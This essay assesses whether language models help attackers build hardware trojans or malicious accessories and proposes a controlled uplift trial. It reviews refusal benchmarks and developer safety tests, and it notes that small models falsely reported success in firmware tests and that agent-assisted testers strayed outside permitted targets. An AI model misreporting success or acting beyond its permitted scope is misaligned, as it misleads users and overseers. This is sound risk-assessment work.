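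A customer also has to wait and to provide information. Tiny Tapeout expected to ship the boards from its September 2025 run around April 2026. When its manufacturing partner Efabless collapsed in early 2025, one batch never reached the factory, and Tiny Tapeout had to move the designs to other runs. Europractice warns of waiting lists for some runs at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Several processes that Europractice lists require export-control paperwork, and one requires a non-disclosure agreement. AIM Photonics, a US organization that makes optical chips, asks non-members for a non-disclosure agreement, a services contract and an export-control form. The research programme CXR chooses the users of its 28-nanometre run competitively, with selection in April 2026 and tape-out planned for November.

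A model can help its user fill in forms and avoid a design error that would waste a run, but it can't speed up the factory. A designer whose chip comes back with a fault has to wait for the next run, and Europractice lists only two dates in 2026 for TSMC's 7-nanometre process.

Making a complete commercial chip costs far more. Hu and Ash estimate that remaking a faulty one can cost $5 million to $7 million or more, depending on the process. *Design Conductor 2.0* estimates that the masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print a circuit, cost over $30 million for a 2-nanometre chip. At those prices, an outsider is very unlikely to produce a convincing copy of a leading processor, however good the language model is.

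### Getting into someone else's product

Ordering a chip from one of these services doesn't put it in anyone else's product. *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023) describes three positions from which an attacker could plant a trojan: at an outside supplier of circuit blocks, inside the company that designs the chip, or at the factory. The paper assumes that an insider at the design company has both the expertise to add a trojan and access to the whole design. Many studies make a similar assumption, which leaves out the case where a model would matter most, an insider who has access but lacks the expertise.

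Leading-edge factories cost so much to build that even nation states outsource fabrication, according to *T-TER*. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) reports that the US government has called untrusted factories the most significant weakness of the microelectronics supply chain. This is a judgement about exposure to attack, since no factory trojan has been publicly confirmed in a commercial chip. *T-TER* assumes that the attacker works at the factory or one of its partners and has the complete layout, but still considers it infeasible to rework the entire design within the hard deadlines set by fabrication contracts.

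Thieves have obtained other closely guarded designs. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes China's theft of many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost more than $50 billion. According to the talk, the attackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and moved from there to others. A capable state could do this without a language model.

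The stolen plans helped China build a similar aircraft, but to insert a trojan, an attacker has to change the version of the design that the company will manufacture, as well as obtain a copy. There is little evidence that models help with either task when the design is private.

For malicious accessories and implants, the corresponding obstacle is physical delivery, since somebody has to send the package or enter the building.

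It is unknown whether a model helps an attacker stay undetected, because no public experiment appears to have compared how well a company's own engineers find trojans made with and without a model's help.

### For whom circuit skill was the limit

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses RAND's five levels of attacker, which run from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Skill at circuit design is only a small part of the difference between an amateur and a state.

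A state can employ circuit designers, so a lack of skill has rarely stopped it. It may also have intelligence officers, influence over suppliers and years to work on one target. A model could let the state's engineers work faster or attempt more operations at once, which might matter a great deal to the victims, but it wouldn't give the state a new ability.

Criminal groups have mostly avoided the problem by buying hardware, as in the FIN7 mailings and the attack on the bank. They might need to build their own if defenders learned to recognize the products on sale, but the known cases give little sign of unmet demand for custom devices.

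A novice lacks almost everything an attack requires. Writing firmware for a small custom device used to be a real obstacle, and language models have removed much of it. The novice still has to assemble the device, get it to a target and know what to do once it is connected. A novice who learns to write the circuit for a trojan in a commercial chip is still almost as far from success as before.

Circuit skill is most likely to be the last obstacle for an insider who isn't a circuit designer, or who, like the engineer Kokolakis and colleagues describe, doesn't know the chip in question. Such a person still has to want to carry out the attack, and risks leaving a record of the change under their own name. The number of such insiders who would try is unknown and probably small.

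### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much access matters. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an attack on a company's chip succeeds only if the attacker designs a working trojan, gets it into the version that the company manufactures, and keeps it hidden for long enough:

P(success) = P(design) × P(access) × P(undetected)

The outsider is a hobbyist with no connection to the company. The insider works there but has no training in circuit design. Even without a model, the insider has a better chance of designing the trojan because they can use the company's files and tools.

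| Attacker | Design | Access | Undetected | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a model | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00025 |
| Outsider with a model | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Insider without a model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Insider with a model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The model raises the insider's chance of success by 16 percentage points and the outsider's by only 0.275, although it triples the insider's chance and multiplies the outsider's by 12. Even if the model designed a perfect trojan every time, the outsider's chance would be only 0.5 percent.

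Whether a language model adds more harm through outsiders or insiders also depends on how many of each attempt an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases its estimates on the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. If attempts per attacker and damage per success were the same for both groups, there would have to be 58 outsiders for every insider for the language model to add as much harm through outsiders as through insiders.

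Multiplying the three chances treats the steps as independent, which they probably aren't. People get jobs at chip companies largely because they can design circuits. Suppose 5 percent of a population can design a trojan and 1 percent have access. If the two are unrelated, 0.05 percent have both. If everyone with access can also design a trojan, 1 percent have both, which is 20 times as many, and a model that teaches everybody else to design trojans adds no capable attackers. Assuming independence would then understate the original danger and overstate the uplift.

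How an attacker carries out one step can also affect the chance of success at another. Suppose a trojan the insider makes with a model is easier to spot than one made by somebody who fully understands the chip, so the chance of staying undetected falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The insider's chance of success with a model then falls from 24 percent to 12, and the uplift falls from 16 percentage points to 4.

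*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) models a software attack using the chance that the attacker completes each step, given that they have completed the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances is valid even if the steps are related. But they are hard to estimate for hardware, because there is almost no data on, say, how often a trojan stays hidden once an insider has inserted it.

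### Whether agents will help with access too

The example's weakest assumption may be that a model doesn't help an attacker gain access. Stealing a design from a company's computers is largely a hacking problem, and agents can search for weaknesses and write both code and convincing messages. In the scenarios of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI helped most with gaining initial access to the victim's systems, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Those estimates date from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

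If an agent raised the outsider's chance of access from 1 to 10 percent, and the outsider also had help with design, the outsider would succeed 3 percent of the time, 120 times as often as without a model. Each insider would still gain more than each outsider, but the two groups would add equal harm if there were five or six outsiders for every insider, instead of 58. The outsider's chance of access would have to rise to about 53 percent for the two to gain equally.

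Among the kinds of access an attacker might need, an agent would probably help most with copying files over a network. Getting an altered design through a company's reviews also requires deceiving people who know the chip well, and installing an implant requires someone to be physically present. A chip company that relies on keeping its source code secret may therefore lose its protection sooner than one that relies on checking every change to the code.

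## Evaluations that would measure the risk

No public trial appears to have measured how much a language model raises anyone's chance of building malicious hardware. Researchers have tested whether models agree to help with hardware attacks and how well models break into software. Researchers have also run trials with human participants, but in biology and network security. A similar trial for hardware is feasible with harmless tasks, though it would need hundreds of participants to detect anything but a large effect.

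### Whether models agree to help

In *HarmChip*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse malicious requests about hardware. They turned 120 threat scenarios in 16 areas, including trojans, firmware and chip manufacturing, into an easy set and a hard set of 360 requests each. They gave both sets to 16 models. One of those models, Gemini 3 Flash, also judged whether each answer contained material useful in an attack.

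On the hard set, the four most resistant models complied with under 10 percent of the requests, and the least resistant, Mistral's Devstral 2512, complied with all of them. The models fell into two groups, separated by a wide gap between the eighth most resistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 12.5 percent, and the ninth, Gemini 3 Flash, at 47.2 percent. Refusals have improved at OpenAI, where GPT-4.1 complied with nearly every request and the newer GPT-5.4 complied with very few.

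Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 44.2 percent of the easy set, so "hard" evidently means harder for the attacker. This is difficult to reconcile with how Wang and colleagues say they sorted the requests. They write that the hard requests were ones that the three most resistant of six models had answered, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both among those six, refused most of the hard set.

The models complied least with requests about firmware and manufacturing. This is only mildly reassuring about malicious accessories, because much of the firmware in them is too ordinary for a model to refuse. Step-3.5-Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, had the lowest compliance of any model. In one published example its reply was empty, which the researchers attribute to a filter, so its score may reflect the service that ran the model as much as the model itself.

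HarmChip measures how willing models are to answer malicious requests, but nobody compiled or simulated the answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an alarming answer might not work and a harmless-looking one might. For example, most of the trojans Llama 3 wrote for GHOST compiled but failed a later check. Even a correct answer wouldn't be evidence of uplift if the person asking could have found it in a textbook.

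The paper also concludes that models refuse legitimate security requests, such as those from engineers developing defences. This is plausible, but the paper gives no refusal rate for these. Its only score is the share of malicious requests that a model answered.

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on HarmChip but be useless to a chip company's security team. A better test would include legitimate and malicious requests on the same subjects, report a refusal rate for each, and run any code the models supplied.

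### What developers and governments test

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates AI research, misaligned behaviour and cyberattacks, but has no section on hardware. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable is the version released to the public and has stricter safeguards.

The card reports four tests of cyber capability, all of which involve turning software flaws into working attacks. The targets include the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Linux kernel and many open-source programs. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working attacks in 250 attempts on an old version of Firefox, though the test environment lacked some of the browser's defences. None of the tests involves a circuit, firmware or a physical device.

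Fable's cyber safeguards may still cover some hardware misuse. They allow users to search source code for flaws, which mostly helps defenders, but block the same search in compiled programs. The firmware in a purchased accessory is usually compiled, so this rule could obstruct an attempt to repeat what the BadUSB researchers did. But a filter for attacks on software may not flag the writing of new firmware or HDL code as harmful.

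Anthropic also concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to the older Claude Opus 4.8, because most requests that the filter flags go to Opus 4.8 instead. This comparison between models doesn't measure how much either one helps a person.

Anthropic released a successor in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. A working device is better evidence of skill than a benchmark score, but three successes don't give a success rate. The announcement names safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Because Anthropic advertises the model's ability to design electronics, it has good reason to test how that ability could be misused.

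The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also concentrates on software. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites and working out how a program operates without its source code. The institute cautions that they cover only some of the skills real attacks require.

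Those scores are now a year old. In December 2026, two models completed the hardest cyber test the institute had built, a simulated network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) identifies the models as OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

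This may be the most relevant government test for hardware, even though it involves no hardware, because its results are evidence that agents can help an outsider steal a chip company's design files.

### Trials that compared people with and without models

Hong and colleagues' trial of novices in a biology laboratory is the best model for a hardware trial, partly because of what went wrong. The organizers blocked AI tools for 76 participants and gave the other 77 participants models without the usual safety filters. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

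The researchers expected 18.8 percent of the control arm and 40.4 percent of the model arm to complete the core sequence of tasks. They calculated that about 75 people per arm would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But the work proved much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested, and only nine people in the trial completed the sequence. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its null result does not rule out a fairly large effect.

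Cell culture was the exception. In the model arm 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent in the control arm, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The model arm also succeeded about six days sooner.

The result was quite different when the tasks were done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Gupta and colleagues gave written questions and programming tasks in biology to 57 novices, 47 of whom had a scientific background. They report that models made these novices 4.16 times as accurate. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

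For hardware, this suggests that a model will help more with a trojan in HDL code, which is only text until somebody manufactures the chip, than with a device that somebody has to solder. However, a ratio such as 4.16 is hard to interpret without the baseline. It could mean a rise from 1 to about 4 percent or from 20 to about 83 percent, and the second increase is about 20 times as large in percentage points.

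Other trials in biology and chemistry have produced mixed results. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial that split 30 experts into three arms and found no significant uplift from Claude 3. A laboratory study with eight people also found none. A later Anthropic trial reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. The UK AI Security Institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

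The most useful trial in cybersecurity, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an agent, Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone then had eight hours to attack an identical network.

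| Result | With the agent (20 people) | Without it (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who found a weakness in the internal network | 13 | 3 |
| People who tested targets outside the permitted area | 15 | 2 |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the highest scorer overall worked without a model. With the agent, the chance of finding a weakness in the internal network rose from 15 to 65 percent. Because the groups were small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 25 to 75 percentage points. All 40 people broke into the network's outer zone, so few of them can have been complete beginners.

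The researchers also ran the agent once with no human. It scored 76, above the average of either group, but never got into the internal network. A benchmark based on total points would have ranked the agent above most of the people it was helping, even though it failed at the step that mattered most to an attacker. A hardware trial should therefore report the result of each step separately.

Some studies that look like trials lack a fair comparison. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an AI security tool for almost a year and tried to match the results of 29 contestants from the previous year's competition. With only one participant and no random assignment, the study can't separate the tool's effect on the novice's success from the effect of a year of practice.

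Participants' own estimates aren't a good substitute either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from Anthropic's account of a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. They may well have been right, but in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people without models became more convinced over time that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did.

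### A trial for hardware

A hardware trial would need at least two groups of builders: novices with no training in electronics or firmware, and engineers who work with hardware but don't know the particular design. The engineers would resemble the dishonest employee, for whom circuit skill is most likely to be the last obstacle. Reviewers would form a third group and play the role of defenders.

The tasks can be harmless and still require most of the same skills:

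| Group | Task | Time limit | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Build a USB volume knob with an extra feature that no shop sells | Six weeks | It works on a computer supplied by the organizers |
| Engineers | Add a usage counter to an unfamiliar open-source processor on an FPGA | Five days | The counter works and the processor still passes its tests |
| Reviewers | Find undocumented, harmless changes in designs that are mostly clean | Two days | Changes found, with few false alarms |

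Within each group, the organizers would give a current model to half the people, chosen at random. Everyone would get the same workbench, design software, open-source files and budget for parts. The control arm would have internet access with AI tools blocked, as in the biology trial. Four of the 76 people in that trial's control arm still admitted to using AI occasionally.

Participants in the model arm should get an agent that can run a compiler and a simulator rather than just a chatbot, because people who seriously intend to build something will probably choose the better tool. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing. Of those who used models, 54.1 percent relied mainly on general coding agents and only 8.8 percent on chatbots.

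A determined attacker will also practise with the model. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training in using models. The work was physical, but 40 percent of the model arm never uploaded a photograph. A few weeks of practice on unrelated projects would make participants more like a determined attacker. Both arms would need this training, since otherwise the trial would measure the effect of the training as well as that of the model.

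An additional arm in which people use last year's model would show what a new release adds to what is already available. Separate runs of the agent with no human would show whether the person still contributes anything. If the agent alone did as well as engineers who used it, lack of skill would no longer hold back anyone who could get the agent.

The trial should also include a version of the novice task that participants may complete by buying an off-the-shelf product. Without it, the results would apply only to the rarer attackers who need custom hardware.

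Each builder's work would get a score at every step:

1. Identify which part of the design or which component to change.
2. Write code that compiles.
3. Get it to work in simulation.
4. Get it to work on the real device.
5. Keep the device's normal functions intact.
6. Judge correctly whether the finished device works.

The last step requires asking participants whether they think the device works before anyone tests it. Small models have produced false reports of success in firmware tests, and a beginner who believed one would stop too early. Organizers should also record damage and unsafe behaviour, because people with agents in the penetration-testing trial went outside the permitted area far more often than people without them.

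The examiners shouldn't know which participants had access to a model. In the biology trial, two coordinators who took no part in the judging collected the samples and shuffled them. A hardware trial could do the same with numbered circuit boards. The examiners would also have to avoid reading comments in the code, since these might reveal that a model wrote it.

### Measuring the defenders too

An evaluation can use a crossover design, in which each reviewer does some of the work with a model and some without, in a random order, and so serves as their own comparison. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses this design to study whether models help software developers repair security flaws. Its target is 60 participants recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, with two training exercises to exclude people who lack the basic skills.

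Testing the same person with and without a model works well for reviewers, because they can examine many separate circuits. It works less well for builders, because someone who learns to write firmware with a model's help will still know how when building a second device without one.

The reviewers' circuits could include the engineers' finished work. Engineers and reviewers would each work with or without a model, giving four combinations. Comparing these would test whether changes made with a model's help are easier or harder to find, which is one of the largest unknowns about hardware attacks. It would also show whether models help reviewers enough to offset the help they give engineers.

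Most of the circuits should contain no malicious changes, as in ordinary products, because a reviewer who knows that half the designs have been altered will search differently from one who expects to find nothing. The organizers would have to record false alarms and the time reviewers spend, as well as the changes they find.

The engineers wouldn't be trying to hide the counter, so the test would probably overestimate how often reviewers find a deliberately hidden change. Testing concealment properly would mean asking people to practise hiding changes, so it belongs in a restricted study with vetted specialists, if anyone does it at all.

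### How many people the trial needs

The usual standard is 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. The first means that if the model makes no difference, the trial has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting one. The second means that if the model has an effect of the expected size, the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For two success rates, p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, the approximate number of people per arm is

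n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 10 to 40 percent, p̄ is 0.25. The top of the fraction comes to about 2.83 and the bottom is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, so each arm needs about 32 people.

| Success without a model | Success with a model | People needed per arm |
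|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | about 32 |
| 10% | 20% | about 199 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 90% | 95% | about 435 |

The number rises steeply for small effects because the difference between the rates is squared. The last row is for a ready-made USB device.

These figures are for one group of builders, so studying novices and engineers separately would double the total, to 128 builders with 32 per arm or 796 with 199 per arm. In the biology trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. At that rate, a trial would have to recruit about 39 people per arm to finish with 32.

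A trial with 32 people per arm could easily miss a real effect. If access to a language model doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, the trial would detect the difference only about one time in five. A result of "no uplift" would therefore be weak evidence that models don't help, so the organizers should publish the range of effects that their results can't rule out.

Evaluators can learn more from fewer people by scoring each step, because a model may help someone get further even if they still fail at the end. Matching participants by experience, as Yu and colleagues did, also helps by making it less likely that one arm has the better engineers. A pilot with a couple of dozen people could check that the task isn't so hard that almost nobody finishes or so easy that almost everybody does, though the biology trial's organizers were still too optimistic after running pilots.

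### Keeping the results from helping attackers

An experiment on misuse can itself cause harm by training someone who later misuses the skill, producing a dangerous device, or revealing to attackers which tasks a model does best. Using harmless tasks, such as building a volume knob, removes most of the risk of producing a dangerous device and some of the risk of training a future attacker, because a volume knob is no more dangerous than the hobby projects people already share online.

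The organizers would still have to keep all devices in the laboratory, connect them only to isolated computers, and collect the boards at the end. The chat logs would need more protection than the devices because they would record which questions worked. Logs from the restricted study of concealment could amount to a tutorial.

An evaluation's organizers could publish the success rate for each step and withhold the logs, which would still give policymakers most of what they need. Other researchers would need the logs to check the work, and they could examine them on the organizers' computers. AI developers and chip companies should get the details of serious weaknesses before publication.

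Somebody other than the research team should decide what to release. For the biology trial, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security specialists assessed the risks and authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders each had one representative on the board. A hardware trial's board would need specialists in chip security and manufacturing, and would be better without funders, especially any that sell the models being tested.

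### Repeating the trial as models improve

The models tested in a trial can be out of date before its results appear. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on November 9. The laboratory work in the biology trial alone took eight weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during that time, and the researchers added them to the model arm.

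Newer models might change the result. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. If so, better models could produce more uplift even if they still can't teach manual skill through text.

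Repeating a trial with several hundred people for every release isn't practical, but organizers could easily repeat parts of it. They could test each new model alone on the same hardware tasks, then ask it the questions that earlier participants asked and have experts grade the answers. A large jump in either measure would be a reason to repeat the trial with people. Otherwise, repeating it once a year might be enough.

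Each repeat of the evaluation would need new tasks, because a later model may have seen published solutions in training. It would also need a new control arm, because search engines, design software and off-the-shelf products improve over time.

### Which results should change policy

Organizers, developers and governments should agree on what would count as a worrying result before they see the data. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's biology exercise on this point. Scores rose but stayed below the company's threshold, and he asks what higher number would have crossed it. For hardware, one reasonable trigger would be a rise of at least 10 percentage points in the rate of finished, working devices, with the plausible range for that rise entirely above zero.

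The right response depends on which group gained. If engineers with a model become much better at changing an unfamiliar processor, chip companies can no longer assume that employees outside a project lack the skill to tamper with it. They could restrict access to the source code and require a second specialist to approve every change. These rules would also protect against employees who can tamper with a design without a model.

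Finding that models greatly help novices build custom accessories would be a weaker reason to restrict models, because refusing requests for ordinary firmware would mostly inconvenience hobbyists. Limiting which accessories a company's computers accept would make more sense, since this also stops devices that people can buy.

If language models help reviewers more than builders, refusing to answer hardware security questions could do more harm than good. AI developers could then give vetted chip companies and researchers a model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic already does with Mythos for cybersecurity and biomedical research. If the models help builders but not reviewers, developers should add hardware to the misuse tests they run before each release, and governments should pay for better ways to check chips.

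A small trial that finds no significant difference is not a good reason to relax safeguards or stop testing. But with 435 people per arm, a difference close to zero would be good evidence that the model adds little for that group and task. It would then be reasonable to spend the money on factory security and building access instead, until models become much more capable.
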